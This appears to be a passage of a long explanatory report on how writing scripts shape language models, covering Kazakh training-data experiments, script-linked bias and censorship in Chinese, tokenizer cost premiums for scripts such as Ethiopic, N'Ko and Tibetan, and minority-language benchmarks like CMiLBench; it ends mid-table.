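The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 matching answers, and the 2 in front is there because the split could go in either direction. The same calculation for a 14 to 11 split gives about 0.7, so a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more often than not. That split is therefore not evidence that the Cyrillic model favours Kazakhstan.

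Comparing the models with each other gives a firmer result. On the same 25 questions, the Arabic-script model chose the Chinese ending 21 times and the Cyrillic model 11 times. Because the questions were the same, the right test uses only those on which the models disagreed. The published totals don't include the number of disagreements, but every number consistent with them gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.03. The two models probably have different defaults, although 25 questions are too few to measure the difference well.

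A coin toss is also an imperfect baseline. Many countries celebrate International Workers' Day, so a model might assign that ending a higher probability regardless of which Kazakh text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues do not report the probabilities XLM-RoBERTa assigned to the endings before the extra training, so readers cannot tell how much each collection changed them.

The wording of the questions is another weakness. The researchers wrote them in English, translated them into Cyrillic Kazakh with Google Translate, and converted that to Arabic script. Kazakh speakers in China might phrase them differently. The wording probably didn't cause the main result, since wording closer to Kazakhstan's usage should, if anything, have favoured Kazakhstan's answers.

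The hardest problem is that the two collections differ in much more than their alphabet, including their countries of origin and the kinds of website they draw on. MC² is mostly news, while CulturaX is a general web collection, which may be why the Cyrillic model learned no clear default from its Kazakh text. The models also had different starting points, because XLM-RoBERTa had already been trained on Kazakh in Cyrillic but not in Arabic script.

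A third model, trained on Kazakhstan's text converted into Arabic letters, could have separated the effect of script from that of source. The conversion is easy, but Zhang and colleagues did not train such a model. If its answers had matched the Cyrillic model's, the content of the text would explain the difference between the original two models. If its answers had been closer to those of the model trained on text from China, the alphabet would have had an effect of its own. Such an effect is possible because XLM-RoBERTa had already been trained on Uyghur, which people in China write in a similar alphabet.

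The experiment shows that Kazakh text from two communities can give the same model different defaults. The script identifies which community wrote the text, but there is no evidence that Arabic letters themselves make "renminbi" more likely. The result still counts against treating converted text as a full substitute for text originally written in Arabic script, because changing the letters of a text from Kazakhstan adds nothing about Sayram Lake.

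### Evidence from Chinese and Punjabi

Chinese is a useful comparison because converting between its two scripts mostly means swapping one character for another. Mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones. Vocabulary also varies by region. A computer mouse is *shubiao* in mainland China and *huashu* in Taiwan, and swapping characters doesn't turn one word into the other.

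In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. They gave each model each thing's definition and asked for its name 15 times in each script. An answer counted as misaligned if it named the right thing with the other region's word, even if the model had converted a mainland word into Traditional characters.

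When asked in Traditional characters, the models gave the mainland word at least three times out of 15 for an average of 37.5 of the 110 items. When asked in Simplified characters, they gave the Taiwanese word that often for an average of only 4.4 items. Every model, including two built specifically for Taiwan, gave more misaligned answers in Traditional characters. A user in Taiwan could therefore get an answer in the right script but with a mainland word, the same fault a converted training corpus would have.

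Lyu and colleagues counted the words in nine public text collections. The Taiwanese words that models tended to replace were relatively rare, even in collections of Traditional Chinese. A shortage of text from Taiwan therefore seems to partly explain the replacements, although the researchers could not check the models' own training data.

Even here, a script only roughly identifies a community. The mainland word for pineapple, *boluo*, counts as an error for Taiwan, where people say *fengli*. Hong Kong uses Traditional characters, as Taiwan does, but the usual word there is the local form of *boluo*.

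A second task gave the opposite result. Lyu and colleagues showed each model 20 names, ten common in mainland China and ten in Taiwan, and asked it to choose the best-qualified employee. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often. Further tests linked this partly to a preference for particular characters and partly to how tokenizers handle the two scripts. A difference in results between scripts can therefore have causes other than what each community writes about.

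On political subjects, the choice of script can change the substance of an answer. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) gave popular models prompts that were identical except for the script. They then used a classifier, which was right 91% of the time on known examples, to judge whether each answer looked more like text that had passed through Chinese censorship or text that had not. In every model they tested, prompts in Simplified characters produced answers closer to censored text.

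For instance, when asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, food and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but the classifier detected the same tendency across the models.

The closest parallel to the Kazakh experiment is an earlier study by Yang and Roberts, which Ahmed and colleagues summarise. It compared word embeddings (the numerical values that a program learns for each word) trained on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia in mainland China, with those trained on Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets linked topics censored by the Chinese Communist Party with very different adjectives. As with Kazakh, training on text from different communities produced different associations within one language.

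The evidence for Punjabi is thinner. In *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'*, Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina (2026) asked GPT-4o about a picture of a festival. The model concentrated on Sikh features when the question was in India's Gurmukhi script and on Islamic ones when the same question was in Pakistan's Shahmukhi. The researchers give this as an example and do not report how often it happened. They also acknowledge that Punjabi scripts and religious associations are difficult to separate in a test based on local culture.

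The Chinese and Punjabi tests of already trained models support the idea that a script can lead a model to draw on one community's text, but they cannot show what would happen if a developer replaced that text with text converted from another script. The Mongolian and Kazakh experiments changed the training text directly, but they were small and did not separate the effects of several possible causes.

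### When most of the available text is official news

Zhang and colleagues conclude that converting text from a larger script may lose the "cultural nuances" of a smaller one. Their examples, the currency and the May holiday, are a weak guide to those nuances because they are facts about a state. On 1 May, China celebrates International Workers' Day and Kazakhstan celebrates People's Unity Day, which replaced the Soviet-era Labour Day in 1995. A model could learn such facts from government announcements without learning anything about Kazakh songs, jokes or family life.

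Much of the Arabic-script Kazakh online comes from official media. CulturaX labeled Kazakh pages from some sites as Uyghur. One of these sites, the Kazakh edition of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, supplied 9% of all documents in the Uyghur section. Zhang and colleagues warn that MC² may also contain the biases of its news sources.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how such text can affect a model. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on scripts from the Chinese government and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes approved content, then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.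 Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of this text in place.

The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates, and a third on a random sample of the remaining Chinese text in CulturaX. All three became more favourable to the Chinese government when questioned in Chinese, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80% of the time.

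A related pattern appears outside China. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a test in which GPT-5.5 answered questions about the politics of 38 countries, in English and in each country's main language. The less free a country's media, the more often GPT-5.5 described those in power more favorably in that country's language than in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries may explain part of it. The test compared languages rather than scripts, so it could not show whether Kazakh in Arabic letters and Kazakh in Cyrillic produce different descriptions of the same government. It also included only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country.

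Nobody has repeated the scripted-news experiment on Kazakh, Tibetan or Mongolian. The effect could well be stronger in these languages than in Chinese, because a small collection has less independent writing to balance the official text. If so, replacing converted text from Kazakhstan with native text from China would correct the currency and the holiday but also bring in the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang. A Kazakh reader in Xinjiang may want those corrections without the government's account.

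Text in a community's own script may have been translated from another language. About 1% of the Kazakh documents in MC² contain Chinese characters. Zhang and colleagues read a sample of 50 and found that 28% had whole sentences in both languages, many of them translations of each other. They also found Chinese names and titles left in Chinese characters because these had no official Kazakh form. The sample is too small to show how much of the corpus is translated. But a news report translated from Chinese could pass every check for language and script even though no Kazakh writer chose what it says.

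MC² also has pages on literature, art and religion, which are more likely to hold local cultural knowledge. Books would add more, but copyright prevented Zhang and colleagues from including them. The specialists Antonijević Ubois interviewed described the same problem with Serbian. Most of the text they can collect from the web is news, entertainment and casual conversation, while copyright keeps them from using literature.

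## Why do users of some scripts pay more for the same text?

A shortage of text in a script also makes models more expensive to use in that script. Companies usually charge for access to their models by the token, and a tokenizer built from a sample with little Amharic splits an Amharic sentence into several times as many tokens as its English translation. An Amharic speaker can therefore pay several times as much as an English speaker for the same question and answer.

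*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) compared translations of the same sentences in 200 languages. With the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used, Shan, a language of Myanmar, took 15 times as many tokens as English. An independent study, *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar et al., 2023), examined commercial pricing in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results.

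### How a tokenizer gets its list of tokens

Most large models use byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. In its usual form it builds the list of tokens from a sample of text as follows:

1. Start with the 256 possible bytes as the list, and treat the sample as a string of single bytes.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens within words.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token, add it to the list, and replace the pair with it throughout the sample.
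4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list reaches its planned size, typically between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 English words (*hand* 400 times, *sand* 300, *sing* 200 and *ant* 100) and the Amharic greeting ሰላም ten times, so English words appear a hundred times as often. Each of the greeting's three letters takes three bytes: 225 136 176, 225 136 139 and 225 136 157.

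| Step | Pair joined | Occurrences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + n | 800 | an |
| 2 | an + d | 700 | and |
| 3 | h + and | 400 | hand |
| 4 | s + and | 300 | sand |
| 5 to 7 | s + i, si + n, sin + g | 200 each | sing |
| 8 | an + t | 100 | ant |
| 9 | 225 + 136 | 30 | the start of each Amharic letter |

After eight steps, every English word is a single token and the Amharic word is still nine tokens. The ninth step shortens it to six, and it would take five more steps to make it one. This sample runs out of English pairs at step eight, but a real one never does, because it contains so many English names, word endings and pieces of computer code. Any English pair that occurs more than 30 times is merged before the Amharic one. The process stops when the token list is full, and most words in the rare script are still split into several tokens.

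The fragments may be smaller than a letter. For example, the token made of bytes 225 and 136 contains the first two of an Amharic letter's three bytes, and 64 different letters begin with it. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that unrelated characters can share tokens in this way just because they share bytes.

Because strings are chosen only by frequency, the list can also fill up with odd strings from the web. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" but needed six tokens for the four-letter Bulgarian word защо ("why").

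### What extra tokens do to price, delay and context

Researchers use two measures of how finely a tokenizer cuts a language:

fertility = tokens ÷ words

token premium = tokens in a text ÷ tokens in the same text in English

After eight steps in the example above, Amharic has a fertility of 9 and English has a fertility of 1. Both measures depend on the tokenizer, so a language's premium varies between companies' models.

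If a company charges the same price per token in every language, a question and answer that cost one cent in English cost six cents at a premium of 6. The premium also reduces how much content fits in a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. At a premium of 6, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content as about 21,000 tokens of English. Earlier parts of a conversation therefore drop out sooner, and fewer documents fit alongside the question.

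Extra tokens delay a model more when it writes an answer than when it reads a question. It writes one token at a time, so an answer with six times as many tokens takes about six times as long. Reading is much faster because the model can process the question's tokens together. When Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a small model that only reads text, Shan needed about 19 times as many tokens as English but took only about twice as long.

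Pricing rules can make the gap in cost larger than the gap in token counts. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a long task in which every turn added the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens and the program resent the whole history. Because the French text took 1.41 times as many tokens, the French prompt passed the limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. People on a flat monthly fee don't pay by the token, although they may reach a usage limit sooner.

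Extra tokens also make training more expensive. Developers normally cut training text into blocks of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many blocks and about twice the cost. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost, because a model compares each token with all the others in its input. That estimate is probably too high, since the fixed block length limits how many tokens are compared.

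### How large the premiums are

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, June 2026) has the most detailed figures for African scripts. It compares 11 tokenizers on 19 African languages, using about a thousand sentences from FLORES, a collection that translators have put into some 200 languages. English needed fewer tokens in all 209 combinations. The smallest gap was for Swahili with the tokenizer of an open model called BLOOM, where Swahili needed 1.29 times as many tokens as English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, which GPT-4o also uses, the ratio averaged 1.76 for the 16 languages in Latin script and 7.08 for the two in Ethiopic script, and it was 8.92 for N'Ko.

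| Language and script | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Latin | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.69 |
| Yoruba, Latin | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.34 |
| Zulu, Latin | 2.90 | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.87 |
| Amharic, Ethiopic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 2.47 | 5.16 |
| Tigrinya, Ethiopic | 8.86 | 6.79 | 2.82 | 4.73 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.73 | 5.96 |

Google's Gemma 4 cuts the Amharic premium to 2.47 but leaves N'Ko at 8.73. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has the lowest N'Ko premium, even though its token list is shorter, with about 152,000 tokens to Gemma 4's 262,000. A longer list evidently helps a script only if some of the extra tokens are in that script.

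Shan shows the same uneven progress. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) compared ten tokenizers from 2018 to 2024 on another part of FLORES. The Shan premium was 19.09 with GPT-2's tokenizer, 15.33 with GPT-4's and 8.10 with GPT-4o's. The Hindi premium fell from 7.51 to 4.83 and then to 1.59. Hindi's premium is now close to that of French or German, while Shan text still costs about eight times as much as the same text in English.

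The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a useful check because it has the same legal content in hundreds of languages. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted the tokens in 27 of its articles in 31 languages. The token premium for Amharic was 9.99 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 6.76 with GPT-4o's. Câmara founded a company that develops language models and declares this as a conflict of interest, but anyone can repeat the counts with public tools.

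For some scripts, the premium depends heavily on which company's model is used. On a set of translated news articles, Serval found premiums of 10 to 14 for Tibetan, Khmer, Lao and Dhivehi (the language of the Maldives) with the least suitable tokenizers. The premium for Khmer was 14.32 with the tokenizer from the French company Mistral and 2.43 with the one from Google's Gemma 3.

A premium cannot show which company is cheapest, though, because it compares a tokenizer's token count for a language only with the same tokenizer's count for English. Anthropic's tokenizer for its fifth-generation Claude models used about 84,000 tokens for the English articles, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. Its French premium of 1.45 was lower than several rivals' premiums, but it still used far more tokens for the French text than they did.

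Very low premiums can also be misleading. Some older tokenizers replace any character they lack with a marker for "unknown", and a whole word can become a single marker. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese with the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, and suggest that its list includes many Chinese characters. But by their own count, only ten characters in the list take three bytes, as Chinese characters do. Most of the Chinese text had probably become unknown markers, which lower the token count but lose the text. This probably also explains their figure of 0.49 for Shan with Google's multilingual BERT. Petrov and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out any language in which more than 10% of characters became unknown.

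### Why tokens per word can mislead

Somide calculates the premium by dividing a language's fertility by that of English, and describes the result as the extra tokens people pay "for the same meaning". That is true only if both languages use the same number of words. Since tokens are fertility times words, the correct formula is:

token premium = (fertility ÷ English fertility) × (words ÷ English words)

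Amharic often expresses in one word what takes English two or three, such as a verb with its subject and object, so it needs fewer words. Churchill and Skiena counted the tokens for whole sentences and found an Amharic premium of 5.91 with the tokenizer for which Somide reports 7.36. The two figures agree if Amharic uses about 80 words where English uses 100:

- English: 100 words × 1.22 tokens per word = 122 tokens
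- Amharic: 80 words × 8.97 tokens per word ≈ 718 tokens
- premium: 718 ÷ 122 ≈ 5.9

The figure of 80 words is an estimate, because the two studies used different FLORES sentences and averaged them differently. Somide estimates the yearly cost of a service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out, at prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The service would cost about $183,000 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. With the corrected premium, the Amharic service would cost about $1.08 million, so Somide's estimate was about a quarter too high, but it would still cost far more than the English one.

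The error can also go the other way. The table compares Somide's figures with Câmara's counts for the Declaration, using the same tokenizer.

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Tokens for the same text, relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |
| Igbo | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |

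Measuring cost per word makes Zulu and Kinyarwanda look more expensive than they are, because their words are long, and makes Hausa and Yoruba look cheaper than they are. Somide's ranking therefore partly reverses when the languages are compared on the same text. Zulu is the most expensive Latin-script language per word, but Yoruba and Hausa both cost more than Zulu for the same text.

Part of the difference comes from the texts themselves. Câmara's premium for Vietnamese on the Declaration is 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena's, on a different text, is 1.50 with the same tokenizer. Software can store an accented letter either as one code point or as a plain letter followed by separate marks, which need extra tokens, and the Declaration's Vietnamese text probably uses separate marks. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer joins such marks to their letters first, and its Vietnamese premium on the Declaration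 is only 1.47. Separate marks may also have inflated the Yoruba figure.

The N'Ko premium of 8.92 needs the same correction as the Amharic one, but it is not known whether the correction would raise or lower it. The true premium would be 10.7 if N'Ko writers used 120 words where English writers use 100, and 7.1 if they used 80. Petrov and colleagues rejected tokens per word as a measure because languages use different numbers of words to say the same thing, and because some do not mark where words begin and end.

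### Byte length and missing tokens

Some scripts need more bytes for the same text, and this ratio is called the byte premium. It measures the cost before any tokenizer has joined anything. It also allows a simple division of the token premium into two parts:

token premium = byte premium × (English bytes per token ÷ the language's bytes per token)

The second factor is high when English tokens are long and the other language's tokens are short. Petrov and colleagues published both premiums for several languages, so dividing one by the other gives the second factor. The token premiums are for GPT-4's tokenizer.

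| Language and script | Byte premium | Second factor | Token premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, Latin | 1.19 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Bulgarian, Cyrillic | 1.89 | 1.4 | 2.64 |
| Arabic | 1.60 | 1.9 | 3.04 |
| Burmese, Myanmar script | 3.51 | 3.3 | 11.70 |
| Dzongkha, Tibetan script | 3.64 | 3.4 | 12.33 |
| Shan, Myanmar script | 3.94 | 3.8 | 15.05 |

Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, would be about 3.6 times as expensive as English if price depended only on bytes. The rest of its premium comes from a token list that joins English letters into long tokens but leaves Tibetan letters in pieces. This division is only arithmetic and does not prove what caused the premium, because a word on the list counts as one token however many bytes it has.

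Comparing N'Ko and Amharic gives better evidence, because the bytes stay the same while the tokenizers change. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Amharic, whose letters take more bytes, had the higher figure (9.68 against 8.82 for N'Ko). With GPT-5's, N'Ko had the higher one (8.92 against 7.36), and with Gemma 4's, N'Ko's figure was three and a half times Amharic's. Word counts cannot explain the reversal either, since the sentences were the same each time. The newer tokenizers must have more tokens for Ethiopic, Amharic's script, but hardly any more for N'Ko. Nine of the 11 tokenizers Somide tested gave almost exactly 10.87 tokens per N'Ko word, as they would if none of them had tokens for N'Ko letters and all fell back on single bytes.

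Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta also lengthened its token list from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on ten times as much multilingual text. The Amharic premium fell from 9.67 to 3.05, while the N'Ko premium stayed at about 8.8.

Text in Latin script can still be expensive. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about fixing Python programs into five languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had the highest premium (2.37), followed by Tamil (2.09), Hindi (1.72), Bengali (1.56) and Arabic (1.44). The Yoruba came from machine translation, so the exact figure is uncertain. Yoruba marks tones and some vowels with accents and dots, and the letter ọ̀ takes five bytes, more than any single Ethiopic letter. A tokenizer trained on little Yoruba has few tokens for such combinations.

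A language that shares a script with English can also share some of its tokens. Petrov and colleagues give the example of "hotel", which English, Spanish, Polish and many other languages spell the same way, so one token serves them all. The Korean word, 호텔, needs tokens that only Korean text can make frequent. Tibetan and N'Ko have the same disadvantage, and much less text than Korean to offset it.

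Comparing one language in two scripts removes differences of grammar and vocabulary. Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, has FLORES translations in both Latin letters and Tifinagh, its traditional script. Of the languages Churchill and Skiena plotted, it had the largest difference in premium between scripts, with a much lower premium in Latin. Their average across all ten tokenizers probably understates the premium for Tifinagh, because some of the tokenizers replace missing characters with unknown markers. Script does not always change the premium, however. Petrov and colleagues found a premium of 1.75 for Kashmiri in both Arabic and Devanagari script with the tokenizer of MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages. The tokenizer's vocabulary covers both scripts because Urdu is written in Arabic script and Hindi in Devanagari.

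Experiments confirm that the sample of text used to train a tokenizer has a large effect on the premium. Serval trained tokenizers on the same amount of text, each with a list of 50,000 tokens, and varied only the share of French and English. The French premium was about 1.8 with no French in the sample and 1.17 with 25% French. With only French, it was about 0.75, meaning English needed more tokens than French. Both languages use the Latin alphabet, so script did not cause the change.

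Equal amounts of training text would not remove every difference, though. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on only one of 97 languages. Premiums remained even though no language shared a token list with English. The study links them to the size of the list and to the rule that stops tokens from crossing word boundaries. This rule adds more tokens in languages with many short words, because each word needs at least one token.

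### Do higher premiums go with worse answers?

Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between a language's premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in it. Somide had expected lower accuracy in languages with higher premiums. The accuracy figures were averages over three published tests, of general knowledge, logical inference and school mathematics. Wolof and Swahili have almost the same premium (1.52 and 1.54), but GPT-4o scored 37% in Wolof and 74% in Swahili. In Amharic, with a premium of 7.36, it scored 59%.

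These examples show that the size of the premium does not reliably predict the quality of the answers. Somide attributes accuracy mainly to how much text in a language the model trained on. This is plausible, but the study did not measure that amount.

The correlation is weak evidence. With 15 languages, a result of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Amharic also pulls the correlation towards zero, whatever the pattern among the other languages, because its premium is more than three times the next highest and its score is almost exactly the average of the 15. Without Amharic the correlation was 0.21, still too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and all the remaining languages use Latin script. The tests did not cover Tigrinya or N'Ko, so the result is very little evidence of whether high premiums harm accuracy in other scripts.

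A tokenizer comes with its model, so a developer who switches from GPT-5's tokenizer to Gemma 4's also switches models. A comparison of languages within GPT-4o cannot show whether GPT-5 or Gemma 4 gives better answers in Amharic, so it does not support Somide's further conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without worrying about quality.

A larger analysis by Lundin and colleagues found the opposite pattern. It compared fertility (tokens per word) with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, for ten models in five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, accuracy was lower where fertility was higher. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. None of the 12 involved GPT-4o,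 so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

The 50 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same languages and many of the models learned from similar web text. A language with little text online will tend to have high fertility and low accuracy in all of them, even if the extra tokens don't reduce accuracy. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of scarce text from the effect of extra tokens. They place Amharic in the middle of their fertility range, whereas Somide puts it far above every Latin-script language, so the two studies may have counted its words or tokens differently.

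## How well do models work in minority languages with scripts of their own?

The accuracy figures from Somide and from Lundin and colleagues come mostly from languages in Latin letters. CMiLBench is a better source for scripts such as Tibetan. Li and colleagues digitised exam papers for this benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), which has 8,221 items in each of Tibetan, Uyghur and traditional-script Mongolian, or 24,663 in total. The best model tested did fairly well in all three languages, but most of the others did little better than guessing in Mongolian.

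### What the 14 models scored

CMiLBench has 17 tasks in three groups. Foundation tasks test general skills, such as sorting texts by topic, reading comprehension, school mathematics and general knowledge. Minority-knowledge tasks cover translation, idioms and grammar, as well as each people's history, customs and traditional medicine. Safety tasks test whether a model can recognise, for example, discrimination or illegal business conduct. Li and colleagues tested six commercial models and eight open ones, and scored every task from 0 to 100.

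| Tasks and model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, average of 14 models | 44.2 | 31.7 | 46.9 |
| Foundation, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Foundation, GPT-5.1 | 60.0 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| Knowledge, average of 14 models | 32.1 | 19.9 | 39.1 |
| Knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash | 66.8 | 48.2 | 66.1 |
| Knowledge, GPT-5.1 | 36.4 | 16.0 | 58.2 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score in both groups in every language. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 nearly matched it on Uyghur foundation tasks but fell far behind in Mongolian, probably because it could not read the questions. It solved 84% of the mathematics problems in Uyghur and 78% in Tibetan, but only 11% in Mongolian. The problems are translations from a Chinese set of school exercises, so the arithmetic cannot have been much harder in Mongolian.

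The averages look better than they are, because a model can get many answers right by guessing. Three of the six foundation tasks are multiple choice, with two, three and four options, and topic sorting has seven categories. Random answers would score about 20:

(50 + 33 + 25 + 14 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 20

The Mongolian average of 31.7 is only about 12 points above that.

In the two-option task, a model reads a sentence and decides whether a pronoun refers to a particular person or thing. Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored exactly 63.49% in all three languages, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.51% in Uyghur. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the other always "no". If so, a model could score 63.49% by giving the same answer every time, and 12 of the 14 models scored no higher than that in Mongolian.

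The knowledge score also mixes different abilities. A grammar task with 100 questions counts as much as a set of 1,500 questions on specialist subjects, and translation counts as much as culture. On open-ended questions about culture alone, the models averaged 17 in Tibetan, 4 in Mongolian and 22 in Uyghur.

### Questions from minority sources and questions translated from Chinese

More than half of CMiLBench consists of test questions translated from Chinese, and about a third comes from exam papers, books and other material about the three peoples. Li and colleagues found that models scored 11.4 to 13.9 points lower on knowledge questions from minority sources than on translated ones. They conclude that models can apply what they learned in Chinese more easily than they can answer questions about minority cultures.

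The tasks compared are not specified, and it is easier to score well on a multiple-choice task than on one that requires a written answer. The fairest comparison is between two sets of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, one on general knowledge, translated from Chinese, and the other on specialist subjects, taken from minority sources.

| Questions and model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
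| Translated, average of 14 models | 36.1 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Minority sources, average of 14 models | 31.6 | 27.6 | 38.4 |
| Translated, Gemini 3 Flash | 81.9 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Minority sources, Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

The average gap between the two sets is only 3 to 7 points, partly because many models scored close to 25% on both, which is what guessing among four options would give. Gemini, which could read the questions, had a gap of 29 points in Tibetan, 14 in Mongolian and 23 in Uyghur. A translated test can therefore greatly overstate how well a strong model will answer a Tibetan's questions about Tibetan medicine or history.

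The gap may have causes other than missing cultural knowledge. Questions about medical prescriptions or little-known historical regimes may be hard for anyone, and Li and colleagues do not report how well native speakers did. The original Chinese questions are also public, so models may have seen them with their answers during training. Asking Gemini the minority-source questions in Chinese as well would help show whether it lacks the knowledge, in which case it would do equally badly, or has trouble reading Tibetan, in which case it would do much better.

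An earlier Tibetan benchmark, TLUE, can't show this kind of gap. According to Li and colleagues, all 22,963 of its items are translated from two Chinese test sets, one of general knowledge and one of safety.

Machine-translated test questions can also make a model look worse than it is. In *MiLiC-Eval*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on two versions of the same questions, one by native speakers and one by NLLB-200, a widely used translation program. With the machine translations, average mathematics scores fell by 52% in Tibetan, 29% in Uyghur and 22% in Kazakh, and reading comprehension scores fell by about a fifth in all three languages. The program often repeated words and sometimes left out or changed the numbers in mathematics problems. Li and colleagues also started from machine translation, but linguists corrected every line, which should have removed most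 such errors.

### Who wrote and marked the questions

Gemini Pro used digitised texts to draft the questions about culture and specialist subjects, and experts then revised them. Such questions may be easier for a model from the same family. Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also marked the two tasks with open answers, and they came first and second overall.

Li and colleagues checked the marking against human experts on 450 answers. On more than 84%, the two marks differed by no more than one point on a scale of 0 to 5. The marks are therefore usable for rough comparisons, but they may still reflect a small preference for a model's own answers. Agreement was weakest in Mongolian by one of the main measures, which is not surprising because Claude itself scored only 32 on the Mongolian knowledge tasks.

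The main results hold without the two tasks that models marked. Gemini still leads the knowledge tasks in all three languages, and GPT-5.1 still drops sharply, from 58 in Uyghur to 24 in Mongolian. But Claude's clear second place in Mongolian becomes a tie with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

All the instructions were in Chinese. People who write to a model entirely in Tibetan could get worse results than these.

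### Why the safety scores are hard to trust

Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 25 on foundation tasks and 69 on safety tasks in Uyghur, but only 19 on safety tasks in Mongolian. In Tibetan, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66 on safety tasks, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 51.

Li and colleagues attribute the wide range of safety scores to differences in how developers train models to behave, but that doesn't fit a model that can barely read the question. All the safety tasks are multiple choice, so a model that favours one option will score well on tasks where that option is often correct. GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, got no correct answers on 97 Uyghur questions about service safety, which random guessing would almost never produce. It may have kept choosing an option that was never correct, or replied in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

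Even if a score were reliable, its meaning would be disputed. The safety questions come from CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese test, and one of the five tasks is about values. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026) explains that Chinese rules require AI-generated content to uphold socialist values. A high score on the values task may therefore show that a model agrees with official positions, not that it is safe for a Uyghur or Tibetan user.

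### Reading a script and writing in it

MiLiC-Eval, by the team that compiled the MC² corpus, adds Kazakh in Arabic script and gives a clearer comparison with widely spoken languages. It has about 24,000 items in nine tasks, six of which use the same content in Chinese, English and all four minority languages. Native speakers translated the reading and mathematics questions from Chinese, so differences in subject matter cannot explain differences in those scores. On reading comprehension, where guessing would give 27%, Google's open model Gemma 2 9B answered 94% of questions correctly in both Chinese and English, 59% in Uyghur, 58% in Tibetan, 52% in Kazakh and 43% in Mongolian.

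| Average over all MiLiC-Eval tasks | Tibetan | Uyghur | Kazakh (Arabic script) | Mongolian (traditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
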